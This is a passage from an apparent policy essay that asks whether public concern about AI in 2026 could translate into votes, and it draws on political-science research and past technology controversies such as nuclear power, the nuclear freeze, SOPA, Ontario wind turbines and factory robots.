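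Another possible explanation is competing news, since the war with Iran may well have taken attention from Anthropic's announcement in April. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the share of respondents naming war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% that month to 5% in March and 8% in April. In another pollster's series, Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026), the war was the dominant concern for several weeks before the economy overtook it in late April.

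Competition from other news doesn't explain the rest of the year well, though. In July, fewer people named the war or an economic problem than in any other month from March to September, yet technology stayed below 0.5%. It reached 1% in April, August and September, when 8%, 5% and 7% of people named the war. These changes are too small to show that mentions of technology and the war rose together, but they give no sign that many people were ready to name AI once other news died down.

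The question may also be too blunt. It registered the war in Ukraine and the *Dobbs* ruling within weeks, but it can't show an issue moving from eighth place to fourth among a person's concerns. Blue Rose Research had already found AI rising this way, quickly but from a low rank. If the events of 2026 pushed AI further up without taking it to the top, the concern would appear in ratings but not in Gallup's series.

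The available figures rule out a large immediate reaction to the April announcement and to the first pause, and they are evidence against the idea that the Iran war alone kept AI low all year. They don't show whether AI stayed low because of a lack of victims or because the question was too blunt to detect a change in concern, since either would leave the series flat. Pollsters could distinguish the two by asking the same rating question just before and just after an incident. If the ratings rose while the open question stayed at 1%, the open question would be missing a real change, and if neither moved, the incident had not worried people. Researchers would also need to count the news stories, because an incident that hardly anyone heard about can't test either explanation.

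## How parties and committed minorities turn an issue into votes

An issue can influence elections even when almost nobody calls it the country's most important problem. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) notes that in Gallup's 2017 surveys, fewer than 2% of Americans named gun control and fewer than 0.5% named abortion. Those shares are about as low as AI's in 2026, yet few candidates for Congress would risk being vague about guns or abortion. Such an issue can affect votes because the parties take opposite sides, so that even inattentive voters know which one to choose, or because a small group votes on nothing else.

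### Which party people trust

Issue ownership is a party's reputation for handling an issue better than its rivals. Petrocik (1996) argued in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study* that campaigns help set the criteria by which voters choose, so candidates emphasize the issues on which people already trust them more. For example, a Republican candidate only needs to persuade voters that crime matters this year, because they already see Republicans as tough on crime.

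Most of these reputations last for decades, but Petrocik also allowed for a short "lease" on an issue, which a party gets when its opponents govern badly. A serious AI accident in 2027 could give the Democrats such a lease simply because a Republican is president.

A party's reputation on an issue should matter more to people who care about that issue. Bélanger and Meguid tested this in *Issue Salience, Issue Ownership and Issue-Based Vote Choice* (2005), using surveys from the 1997 and 2000 Canadian elections, which were contested by five main parties. The surveys asked people how important each of several issues was to them personally and which party would be best at handling it. Partisans tend to name their own party as best on every issue, so for each party Bélanger and Meguid left out the people who identified with it.

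In 1997, thinking a party was best at handling an issue made people who considered that issue very important significantly more likely to vote for the party in 15 of 25 combinations of party and issue. Among everyone else, it had a significant effect in 10 of the 25. In 2000, the figures were 18 and 9 out of 30.

Bélanger and Meguid conclude that a party's reputation on an issue affects a vote only if the voter considers the issue important. Their numbers support a weaker claim, since reputation often had an effect among other voters too. In one example, a typical voter who wanted to protect social programs and thought the Reform Party would do this best had a 70.5% chance of voting Reform if the issue wasn't very important to them, and 72.1% if it was. Someone who likes a party for other reasons may also rate it best at protecting social programs, and excluding the party's declared supporters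 wouldn't fully remove this bias.

A party's reputation on an issue also has little effect if people don't know which party has it. Almost a third of the 1997 respondents didn't name a party as best at fighting crime, and for three of the five parties, reputation on crime had no significant effect, whether or not people cared about the issue. The problem is worse for AI. Daniller and colleagues found that half of American adults agreed with neither party on it in July 2026.

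### How parties come to disagree

In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Carmines and Stimson studied how the parties came to divide over race. They used the term "issue evolution" for the process by which an issue changes what the parties stand for and eventually who supports them. In the 1950s, Republicans in Congress supported civil rights about as much as Democrats did, because many southern Democrats defended segregation. The 1958 elections brought more liberal northern Democrats into the Senate. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act, which Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent in that year's presidential election, had voted against.

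On this account, politicians moved first. Voters then noticed that the parties differed, activists sorted themselves between the parties by their views on race, and over many years ordinary people's racial views and party attachments came to match. By the 1964 survey that RePass analyzed, few Republicans who favored civil rights still expected their party to help.

The political scientist Eric Schickler later disputed the order of events. In *Racial Realignment* (2016), he traced the change to the 1930s and 1940s, when labor unions, Black voters and northern Democrats began pushing the party toward civil rights from below. If he is right, party leaders in Washington settled a question their supporters had been pressing for a generation. On either account, the change took decades, longer than many forecasts allow for a gradual loss of control over AI.

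Most issues never divide the parties this way. Carmines and Stimson thought that politicians compete over which issues will dominate, as species compete in natural selection, and that the party losing on the old issues has the most reason to introduce a new one. This is easy to apply in the United States, where one of two parties is always out of power, but it's less obvious who the losers are in countries with many parties.

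### Parties with little to lose

In *Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition*, Hobolt and de Vries (2015) looked for the losers among 160 parties in 14 Western European countries between 1984 and 2006. They studied European integration, which the large parties mostly supported and preferred not to discuss. For each party, they multiplied how much it emphasized the issue, on a scale from 1 to 5, by how much more opposed to integration it was than the average party. A party with an emphasis of 4 that was three points more opposed than average would score 12.

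Parties that had never been in government scored 1.33 higher than governing parties, other things being equal. Opposition parties that had governed before scored no higher than governing parties, presumably because they didn't want to put off future coalition partners. Losing votes at the last election also raised a party's score, but by only 0.04 for each percentage point lost.

Parties were more likely to raise the issue if their position was close to the average voter's. Parties on the losing side of politics were less likely to raise it when their members disagreed about it. The scores came from surveys of experts in seven different years. Hobolt and de Vries estimated the scores for the years in between, but the main results held without those estimates.

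Challenger parties are parties without government experience that try to break the dominance of the large ones. De Vries and Hobolt (2020), in *Challenger Parties and Populism*, include the early social democrats and the greens among them. Their success depends partly on how the large parties respond. Meguid (2005), in *Competition Between Unequals*, argued that a large party can change its own position on an issue, how much attention the issue gets, and which party voters associate with it. If it ignores the issue, voters may conclude that the issue is unimportant. If it adopts the challenger's position, it can take over the issue and win the voters back. If it attacks the challenger, it draws attention to the issue and confirms the challenger as the party that cares about it.

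Meguid found that these choices explained the vote for green and radical right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000 better than electoral rules or social conditions did. Britain's Greens won 14.9% of the vote in the 1989 European Parliament election. Both large parties then tried to look greener, and Labour eventually took over the issue while the Greens declined, according to *Why New Political Parties Sizzle or Fizzle* (2008), a university's account of Meguid's later book. Voters can easily cast a protest vote in a European election, so the Greens might have declined anyway.

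Adopting a challenger's position doesn't reliably reduce its vote. *Does accommodation work*, a later study of radical right parties, found no support for the claim that these parties lose votes when large parties move toward them. Ignoring a challenger is risky too. Social Europe, a political magazine, argues that doing so makes sense only if the issue is minor or likely to fade, because otherwise the challenger becomes the only choice for people who care about it.

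American election rules make it hard for new parties to compete, so this role usually falls to candidates within the two large ones. The Democrats of 2026 fit much of Hobolt and de Vries's description, even though they had governed many times. They were out of power, they had no coalition partners to offend, and most voters, including most of their own, agreed with them about local data centers. Republican voters were more divided, and their president favored rapid construction, so Republican candidates had good reason to focus on other issues.

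### A few people who care a lot

An issue public, the minority who care strongly about one issue, can defeat a much larger majority.

Suppose 1,000 people vote in an election between two candidates. Fifty, or 5%, want a certain policy and will vote for any candidate who supports it. Another 600 mildly oppose the policy, and the remaining 350 have no opinion. If the policy never came up, each group would split evenly, and the candidates would tie at 500 votes.

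Candidate A supports the policy and candidate B opposes it. A gains the 25 committed supporters of the policy who would otherwise have chosen B. Of the 300 mild opponents who had planned to vote for A, only 1% care enough to switch, so A loses three votes. A wins by 522 to 478, although the policy's opponents outnumber its supporters by 12 to 1. B would win only if more than 25 of those 300 people, about 8%, switched.

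The committed voters have this power only because they could vote for either candidate. If 45 of the 50 would vote for A anyway, supporting the policy would win A just five new votes. If another 50 people voted only for opponents of the policy, the two groups would roughly cancel out.

Bouton and colleagues built this reasoning into a model of a politician who votes on an issue early in their term and again shortly before the next election. The politician wants to be re-elected but also has their own view of the policy. Most voters judge them on other things, but one minority votes for candidates who support regulation and another for candidates who oppose it. The politician has to choose between their own view and winning votes only if the stronger minority disagrees with them.

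In a simplified version with invented numbers, the politician gains 3 points from following their own view. Near the election, pleasing the minority is worth 1 point for each percent of the electorate it makes up, but early in the term it's worth only half a point per percent.

| Size of the minority | Value of pleasing it early | Value near the election | How the politician votes |
|---|---|---|---|
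| 2% | 1 | 2 | By conviction both times |
| 5% | 2.5 | 5 | By conviction, then with the minority |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | With the minority both times |

Only a medium-sized minority makes a politician change sides during the term. A politician who is retiring or sure to win gains nothing by pleasing the minority, and so votes according to conviction throughout the term.

The US Senate is a good place to test this because senators serve six years and a third of the seats are up for election every two years. On any bill, some senators will soon face voters while others have years left. Bouton and colleagues used advocacy groups' lists of important votes. They assumed that Democrats personally favored gun control, environmental rules and abortion rights, and that Republicans opposed them. The stronger minority opposed regulation on guns but favored it on the environment, since people who disliked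 environmental rules rarely voted on that issue alone. Abortion had strong minorities on both sides.

| Issue | Individual votes studied | Who changed in the last two years of a term | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, 1994–2012 | 1,460 | Democrats, toward gun rights | About 7 to 10 percentage points |
| Environment, 1971–2012 | 37,277 | Republicans, toward regulation | 1.3 to 2.2 points |
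| Reproductive rights, 1997–2012 | 4,995 | Neither party | No significant change |

The results match the model's predictions, both across senators voting on the same bill and for the same senator over time. Democrats changed their votes on guns mainly in states with a medium number of gun-magazine subscriptions, a rough measure of how many gun enthusiasts lived there.

Senators who were retiring or held safe seats showed no significant change near an election, as the model predicts. But there were so few of them that the test could easily have missed a real change. In one comparison, Republicans with safe seats became 1.6 points more likely to vote for environmental rules as an election approached, not far below the 2.4-point increase for other Republicans.

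Bouton and colleagues' best-known example is the Senate's failure to expand background checks on gun buyers in April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at a school in Connecticut. Polls put support at 90%. The Senate's rules helped the committed minority, because the measure needed 60 votes and got 54. Support was probably also weaker than the polls suggested, since voters in Maine rejected a ballot measure to expand background checks in 2016, with about 52% against. That is a reason to be cautious about the 2026 finding that 91% of Americans called guardrails for AI important.

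As a voting issue, AI resembles the environment more than guns or abortion. Many people want stricter rules, some of them intensely, while very few would choose a senator to keep AI unregulated. The model therefore predicts that an organized minority that wants AI rules would pull reluctant senators toward regulation as elections approach. If the effect were as small as it was for the environment, it would change only one or two votes in a hundred, but that can decide a close bill.

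Bouton and colleagues chose issues that attracted little lobbying and campaign money by Washington's standards, so committed voters were competing against less money. By contrast, AI companies and their investors have a great deal of money, and they set up super PACs to spend it in the 2026 elections.

### What politicians do when few people are watching

Politicians may respond to opinions that voters don't hold yet. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that members of Congress consider what inattentive voters might think if a rival or an interest group told them about a vote. A senator who expects an attack ad in two years may vote as if the public were already angry. Polls would then show little concern about the issue, even though the senator's guess about public opinion had decided the vote.

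Arnold thought this works best when voters can trace a result back to a politician. They have to notice an effect, connect it to something the government did, and see that their own representative played a part. Voters can do this fairly easily when electricity bills rise near a new data center, especially if the governor offered the company a tax break. A gradual loss of control over AI might meet none of these conditions, because the effects would be hard to notice, companies' decisions would be much of the cause, and a politician's contribution might be a bill that never came to a vote.

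In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules decide who controls large companies, yet few voters follow them. Culpepper found that when the managers of large companies were united, they usually got the rules they wanted. They had lobbyists and expert knowledge, and politicians and journalists tended to defer to them. This advantage shrank when the public paid attention, as it did to executive pay.

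Arnold and Culpepper disagree about how much inattentive voters can restrain politicians, but each could be right about a different part of the same law. A senator can imagine an attack ad about a vote against "AI safety" more easily than one about how much computing power triggers a safety rule, or whether a company may choose its own auditor. Congress could therefore pass a popular AI law whose details suit the companies, and the senators who voted for it would be safe from both voters and lobbyists.

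This matters for gradual loss of control because many of the relevant rules would be technical, and few voters will ask a candidate about them. For example, whether people keep any real control could depend on who must approve an AI system's decisions and whether that person has time to read them.

### Where the parties stand on AI

The Democrats ended 2026 as the party more critical of AI companies. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had called for an immediate halt to new data centers, and that Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers". The article summarizes a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who warned that limiting data centers is much simpler than regulating AI, since companies can build them elsewhere. He also noted that Congress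 had passed no meaningful regulation of social media companies despite years of anger at them.

Democrats agree more about whom to blame than about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to data center construction in 2025, while many Democratic governors and mayors wanted the investment. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed a safety bill for the most advanced AI models in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. A voter who wants strict rules could find Democratic politicians who support them and others who oppose them.

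Republicans are divided as well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. The vote makes Republicans look more united than they were, because Ted Cruz, the Republican who had promoted the measure, gave up and voted to remove it too. But other Republicans had fought it from the start, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri later joined a Democrat in proposing that the government test advanced AI systems before companies release them. Republicans who oppose AI rules talk about competition with China and economic growth, while those who support them talk about children, jobs and the power of large technology companies.

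President Trump's statements about AI changed several times in the fall of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). Three weeks later he set up a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

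These statements leave him free to sign a modest law or veto it. They also make it hard for voters to know the Republican position.

Commentators disagreed about how strong AI laws would be after the election. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI laws had become much more likely. According to Newsroom America, Hashim expected a bill on the most advanced models to pass in early 2027 and thought Trump might sign it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expected the threat of a veto to keep any law modest and welcomed this. If Hashim is right on both points, an election that voters decided mainly on other issues will have changed AI policy.

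### Whether it would help if the parties took opposite sides

Few voters in 2026 saw a difference between the parties on AI. More would see one if Democrats campaigned for strict control of AI and Republicans campaigned against it. But people would also move to the party that shared their views on AI, or change their views to match their party's, so fewer would still have a reason to switch.

These effects can offset each other. Suppose that in a hypothetical electorate of 100,000, 4% of voters give AI real weight, 45% of those prefer one party on it, 40% of that group don't already vote for that party, and a quarter of those switch. That makes 180 people. After several years of polarization, suppose 8% give AI real weight and 75% of those prefer one party on it, but only 10% of that group don't already vote for that party. If a quarter of those switch, that makes 150 people, fewer than before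 even though twice as many voters care about AI.

Polarization could still change policy by changing how the parties behave. Democrats who had promised their activists strict rules would risk a primary challenge if they did nothing, and an organized party can pass a law that most of the public only vaguely supports. People who want AI under firmer control would at least know which party to vote for. Parties can also agree as a way to avoid the subject, since a politician risks nothing by saying that people should stay in charge. A public dispute would force both parties to explain what they would require of companies.

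One argument against a partisan campaign is that Democrats would need Republican votes to pass AI rules. The morning after the election, Hashim reported that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even then Democrats would need four Republican senators. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans. Those votes would be much harder to get if a campaign made opposing AI rules a test of party loyalty for Republicans.

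If Lenz is right that people adopt their party's position on issues they haven't thought much about, many of the Republicans who now think AI is developing too fast would probably change their minds once their leaders told them that slowing it was a Democratic idea. Strict rules probably wouldn't gain as many supporters among Democrats, because most Democratic voters already favor them.

Laws that only one party supports can also be short-lived. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022 without a single Republican vote, and three years later Republicans cut back many of its clean energy subsidies. The Affordable Care Act, which Democrats passed the same way in 2010, survived repeated repeal attempts. It had given millions of people insurance that they would have noticed losing. Rules that prevent a gradual loss of control over AI would have no such obvious beneficiaries, so they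 would be easier to repeal.

Until January 2029, any federal AI law will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes, so the present bipartisan agreement is more useful to advocates of regulation than a sharper contest between the parties. That judgment depends on the agreement producing a law. If Trump vetoes even a modest bipartisan bill, advocates would have much less to lose by making AI a partisan issue in the 2028 election.

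## Earlier technologies that did and did not move votes

Swedish parties took opposite sides on nuclear power in the 1970s, and a party that had governed for 44 years lost the next election. Since then, voters in several countries have had the chance to punish or reward politicians over a technology, with very different results. Researchers have estimated how many votes the technology moved in some elections, but for others there is little evidence beyond the result and the news of the preceding weeks.

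### Nuclear power

Before Sweden's election of September 1976, the parties were divided over plans for as many as thirteen nuclear plants, but not along the usual left-right lines. The governing Social Democrats and the Conservatives supported nuclear power, the Liberals wanted fewer plants, and the Center Party, once a farmers' party, opposed it. The Social Democrats' voters were split, so the party avoided the subject, and a month before the election the issue seemed forgotten. Then on 25 August the Center leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, said that Sweden could dismantle all its nuclear plants by 1985 and promised never to join a government that started another. Nuclear power dominated the rest of the campaign.

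The Social Democrats lost less than one percentage point, but that was enough to give the three non-socialist parties a majority. *The 1976 Election* (Petersson 1978) used interviews with about 2,700 people to explain the defeat and named three decisive issues: nuclear power, state bureaucracy, and union proposals for collective ownership of companies. The Center Party's share also fell by a point from 1973, but Petersson judged its strategy a success because the party had been doing worse before Fälldin raised the nuclear issue.

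The election was close enough for nuclear power to have decided it. The non-socialist parties won about 176,000 more votes than the Social Democrats and Communists, so the lead would have vanished if 88,000 people, or 1.6% of voters, had switched to the other side. Some of the people who moved to the Center Party over nuclear power came from the Liberals or Conservatives, so they didn't add to the non-socialist lead.

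Nuclear power is harder to separate from the other two issues. Support for the Social Democrats fell shortly before the election, when Fälldin's campaign and the attacks on the unions' proposals were both under way. The researchers also interviewed half of their sample before the election and the other half afterward, so comparing the two halves can't show whether a particular person moved to the Center Party because of nuclear power or adopted the party's view of it after moving.

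People who voted for the Center Party to stop nuclear power were soon disappointed, which is a clear example of bundling. Fälldin became prime minister in a coalition with two parties that supported nuclear power, and his government started up a new plant. He resigned in October 1978, and *The Government Crisis in Sweden* (Petersson 1979) attributed the coalition's collapse to the single issue of nuclear power. In the 1979 election, the Center Party fell from 24% to 18% of the vote.

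By then the other parties had found a way to keep nuclear power out of the election. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and a week later the Social Democratic leader, Olof Palme, called for a referendum. Petersson thought Palme was responding mainly to growing opposition within his party and to how voters might react. In March 1980, 58% of voters chose one of two options that let Sweden run up to twelve reactors before eventually closing them. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* reported that the yes vote won by as much as 3 to 1 in the six districts with working reactors. Living near a plant evidently doesn't always turn people against it, perhaps because many of them work there.

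Austria held its referendum before its nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, had opened. Parliament had unanimously ordered the plant, and it was ready by 1978. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, wanted to start it up. The conservative People's Party had long favored nuclear power but opposed this plant, and protesters ranged from left-wing students to traditional conservatives. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted no. The plant never operated, and a month later parliament banned nuclear power. The following May, Kreisky's party won the national election with 51% of the vote, slightly more than in 1975 and its best result ever.

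Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost the referendum, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no besides the plant itself. The no side won by 30,068 votes. If just over 15,000 people voted no to get rid of Kreisky and would otherwise have voted yes, the plant would have been approved without the hint.

By the 1979 election, Austria's parliament had already banned nuclear power, so people who had voted against Zwentendorf could support Kreisky without any risk that he would open it. The election result therefore doesn't show that Austrians cared too little about nuclear power to vote on it. If Kreisky had narrowly won the referendum and started the reactor, some of these voters might have left his party, so losing the referendum may have protected his government.

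The German state of Baden-Württemberg voted on 27 March 2011, sixteen days after the Fukushima nuclear accident began in Japan. The state had four working reactors, and a few months earlier the federal government had extended the lives of reactors across Germany. The state premier, Stefan Mappus, had strongly supported the extension. His party, the Christian Democrats, had led the state since 1953. The Greens and the Social Democrats wanted to close the reactors sooner.

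Within days of the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel, also a Christian Democrat, ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. This made her party's position less credible, though it was also harder to attack. Shortly before the election, a newspaper published minutes in which the federal economy minister appeared to tell industrialists that the coming state elections had influenced the decision. The industrialists' association said the minutes were mistaken.

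The Greens' share of the vote rose from 11.7% to 24.2%, and the Christian Democrats' share fell from 44.2% to 39.0%. The Greens and Social Democrats won 71 of the 138 seats, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state.

Fukushima can't account for all of the Greens' gain since the previous election, in 2006. They were already polling at around 20% before the accident, partly because of a dispute over a new railway station in Stuttgart, where police had used water cannon on protesters. By that measure, the accident added perhaps four points. In neighboring Rhineland-Palatinate, which voted the same day but had no such dispute, the Greens rose from 4.6% to 15.4%. The railway station therefore wasn't the only other cause, as the Greens had also become more popular nationally since 2006. The winning parties in Baden-Württemberg had a majority of only four seats, so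 even a modest effect from Fukushima could have changed the government.

That summer, Merkel's government decided to close all of Germany's reactors by 2022. The Greens had campaigned for this for decades, and once the Christian Democrats adopted it, voters had much less reason to choose between the parties on the basis of nuclear power.

### Nuclear weapons

In the early 1980s, American activists proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. President Ronald Reagan, a Republican, opposed this "freeze," arguing that it would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Many leading Democrats supported it. In the fall of 1982, activists got the proposal onto the ballot in nine states and dozens of cities and counties.

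Voters approved a nuclear weapons freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot, and rejected it in Arizona. The measures were only requests that the federal government seek a freeze, so voters could approve them without giving anything up or changing policy. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it.

In 1984 Reagan, who opposed a nuclear freeze, ran for re-election against Walter Mondale, who supported one. Reagan won 49 states, including all eight that had approved the freeze. In Massachusetts, about 74% had voted for the freeze and 51% voted for Reagan. If the same people had voted both times, at least a quarter of them would have voted for both the freeze and Reagan.

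Reagan's 1984 reelection is good evidence that many people who favored a nuclear freeze didn't base their vote for president on it, but poor evidence that the issue moved no votes. He won by 18 points while the economy was growing fast, so he could have lost several points over the freeze and still won easily. He had also become more conciliatory. In January 1984 he called for dialogue with the Soviet Union, which may have reassured people who had worried about him. Nearly everyone wanted to avoid nuclear war, so a voter could support the freeze and still trust Reagan more to keep the peace.

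The nuclear freeze is probably the earlier case most like catastrophic risk from AI. The danger was enormous but hypothetical, experts disagreed about the remedy, and each country feared falling behind a rival if it acted alone. Activists had a simple proposal, majority support and a presidential candidate who agreed with them, but they couldn't make the issue decide the election.

### Copyright and the internet

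The Swedish Pirate Party, founded in 2006, wanted to legalize file sharing for private use and protect people from online surveillance. The larger parties passed a law in 2008 that let a military agency monitor internet traffic crossing Sweden's borders, and another in 2009 that helped copyright owners identify people who shared files. In April 2009 a court sentenced four men behind The Pirate Bay, a popular file-sharing site, to a year in prison each. The Pirate Party's membership roughly tripled within days.

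Seven weeks later, the party won 7.1% of the Swedish vote in the European Parliament election. In the national election of September 2010 it won 0.65%, about the same as in 2006.

Much higher turnout in the national election explains part of this fall. If all 225,915 people who voted for the party in 2009 had done so again in 2010, they would have made up only 3.8% of the vote. But higher turnout can't explain why the party lost about five-sixths of its voters, falling to 38,491.

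Several reasons are plausible, and the two results alone can't show which ones mattered. The trial was no longer news. Parties needed 4% to enter the national parliament, so a vote for the Pirates looked likely to be wasted. The party also had little to say about taxes, schools or health care, which mattered far more in choosing a national government than in choosing members of the European Parliament. The 2009 result therefore suggests that people will vote on a single technology issue when they think little else is at stake, more than it suggests that the issue had become important to them.

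In the United States, opponents of a copyright bill, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), defeated it without an election. The bill was introduced in the House in October 2011. It would have let the government and copyright owners seek court orders against foreign websites that offered pirated films and music, and search engines, payment companies and internet providers would have had to cut those sites off. Film studios and record companies supported the bill, while internet companies and civil liberties groups opposed it. Each side included Republicans and Democrats.

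On 18 January 2012, the English-language Wikipedia shut down for a day to protest the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and helped its readers find their representatives' contact details. Google collected about seven million signatures against the bill. The news organization ProPublica counted 80 supporters and 31 opponents in Congress before the protest, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents a day later. Congressional leaders shelved SOPA and a similar Senate bill that week.

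The timing is strong evidence that the protest changed legislators' positions, since so many of them moved in a single day. But the White House had already criticized parts of the bills the previous weekend, and some of the new opponents had not taken a position before, so not all 70 changed their minds because of the protest. Legislators moved before anyone had lost a seat over the bills, and it is unclear what they feared. Many had probably never heard from so many constituents about copyright, and, as Arnold would expect, they may have imagined those people voting against them in November. They may also have worried about offending a rich industry.

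The protesters only had to stop a bill, and they had help from companies whose websites millions of people used every day. Opponents of a slow change would lack both advantages. Wikipedia could also let its readers experience, on a small scale, the harm the protesters feared.

### Wind turbines in Ontario

The best evidence that a technology cost a government votes comes from wind power. In 2009, Ontario's Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act, which offered companies long contracts to sell renewable electricity and removed local authorities' power to block wind turbines. In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region, but people near proposed sites complained about noise, the view, house prices and their health, and formed more than 50 groups to oppose the turbines. The Progressive Conservatives, to the right of the Liberals, and the New Democrats, to their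 left, both promised to scrap the contracts, so voters had a clear choice. In the October 2011 election, the Liberals fell one seat short of keeping their majority.

In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2015; journal version 2016), Stokes measured how much the turbines contributed to this loss. Comparing places with and without turbines would be misleading if, for example, companies avoided towns that were likely to resist, or the government rewarded friendly towns by keeping turbines away. But in Ontario, private companies chose the sites and had a strong incentive to pick the windiest ones, and towns couldn't refuse. Wind speed has no obvious connection to changes in how people vote. Stokes could therefore treat the turbines' locations as a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control divide people into groups almost at random.

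The study covered 6,186 precincts, with about 350 voters each, in the elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011. By 2011, 184 of these precincts had a proposed turbine and 52 had a working one. The main model was

Y_it = α₀ + γ_i + δ_t + αD_it + ε_it

Y_it is the Liberals' share of the vote in precinct i in election t, and α₀ is a constant. γ_i covers whatever stays the same about a precinct, such as a long tradition of voting Liberal. δ_t covers whatever helped or hurt the Liberals everywhere in that election. D_it is 1 if the precinct had a turbine and 0 if it didn't, so α is the effect of the turbine. ε_it covers everything else that affected the Liberals' share.

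Suppose, hypothetically, that the Liberals fell from 42% to 33% in precincts without turbines and from 42% to 28% in precincts with them. Nine points of the 14-point fall in the precincts with turbines would have happened anyway, and the turbines account for the other five. This is right only if the two groups of precincts would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Stokes estimated that the Liberals lost 4 to 5 percentage points in precincts with a proposed turbine and 8 to 10 points in those with a working one. The losses extended about three kilometers from the turbines. Stokes also used wind speed to predict where companies would propose turbines, and with this method estimated a loss of about 8 points within that distance. The same method showed no such effect on the 2003 vote, before the policy existed, which makes it less likely that windy places were turning against the Liberals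 for other reasons.

Most of the loss came from people who switched parties. Turnout rose by about two points where companies had proposed turbines, but there was no clear increase in precincts with working ones. Voters mostly blamed the right politicians. The federal Liberals, who were not responsible for the act, lost only one or two points near turbines. Guntermann and Lenz found that American voters knew much less about who was responsible during the Covid-19 pandemic. In Ontario, people could see the turbines, and local groups had put up signs naming the party to blame.

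Although the effect was large in those precincts, by Stokes's estimate it lost the Liberals only about 6,050 votes out of some 4.3 million across the province. It may not have changed the winner in any district, although journalists blamed wind power for the lost majority, and one columnist pointed out that anti-wind groups had targeted ten of the 18 seats the Liberals lost. The estimate also leaves out any votes the policy won the Liberals in cities. Even so, the government stopped approving new wind projects after the election, against the wishes of most Ontarians, because a small group in a few places had persuaded politicians that the policy was politically dangerous.

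Governments that support wind power don't always lose votes where local people oppose it. Researchers estimated that in US elections, each additional 100 megawatts of wind turbines raised the Democratic vote by about 1.7 percentage points and lowered the Republican vote by about 2.1. Incumbents as a group neither gained nor lost votes. Landowners who earn rent from turbines, and residents of towns that tax them, have reason to favor the party that supports wind power, so the result may depend on whether local people share in the money and have a say in the projects.

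### Industrial robots

The spread of factory robots seems to have moved far more votes than wind turbines did, even though hardly any candidates campaigned on robots. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) studied the 2016 US presidential election. Many workers stood to lose well-paid jobs that didn't require a degree. Neither party offered to limit robots, and Donald Trump barely mentioned technology. He blamed trade and immigration for the loss of mining and manufacturing jobs and promised to bring them back.

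The researchers divided the mainland United States into 722 local labor markets and calculated how exposed each was to robots:

E_j = Σ_i l_ij (r_i,2015 − r_i,2011)

Here l_ij is the share of workers in area j who were in industry i in 2011, and r is the number of robots per thousand workers in that industry nationwide. Suppose the car industry adds five robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. An area where 20% of workers build cars has an exposure of 1.0, and an area where 2% do has an exposure of 0.1.

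They then compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. Each extra unit of exposure went with an increase of about 2.0 percentage points. The increase fell to 0.5 points when they accounted for unemployment, education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states.

Areas that were adding robots might also have been changing in other ways that helped Trump. Frey and colleagues therefore recalculated exposure using each area's mix of industries in 1980, which events in the 2010s couldn't have affected. This raised the estimate to 1.3 points. A second attempt, based on robots in European factories, gave 6.8 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Once all the other factors were in the model, the European figures predicted American exposure too poorly to be much use.

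Using the 1.3-point estimate, they calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan if exposure to robots had grown 10% less, and Wisconsin if it had grown 75% less. If it had grown 95% less, she would also have won Pennsylvania and the presidency, but her predicted margin in Pennsylvania was only 0.01 percentage points. The usual statistical range around the estimate is about 0.6 to 2.1 points per unit, and with a value much below 1.3, Trump still wins Pennsylvania and the election. It is therefore reasonable to believe that robots helped Trump, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that they made him president.

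Another possible problem is that the car industry uses more robots than any other, and Barack Obama campaigned in 2012 on having rescued the carmakers. If he was unusually popular in car-making areas that year, some of the later swing to Trump would have happened without any new robots. The researchers accounted for manufacturing in general, and for durable goods such as cars and machinery, but not for car making alone.

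In Western Europe, the parties that gained were on the radical right. They too offered no policy against robots and campaigned mainly on immigration and national control. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) used surveys of individual voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. Individual data can show effects that a town's average may hide, because the same town can have an engineer who installs robots and a welder who loses work to them.

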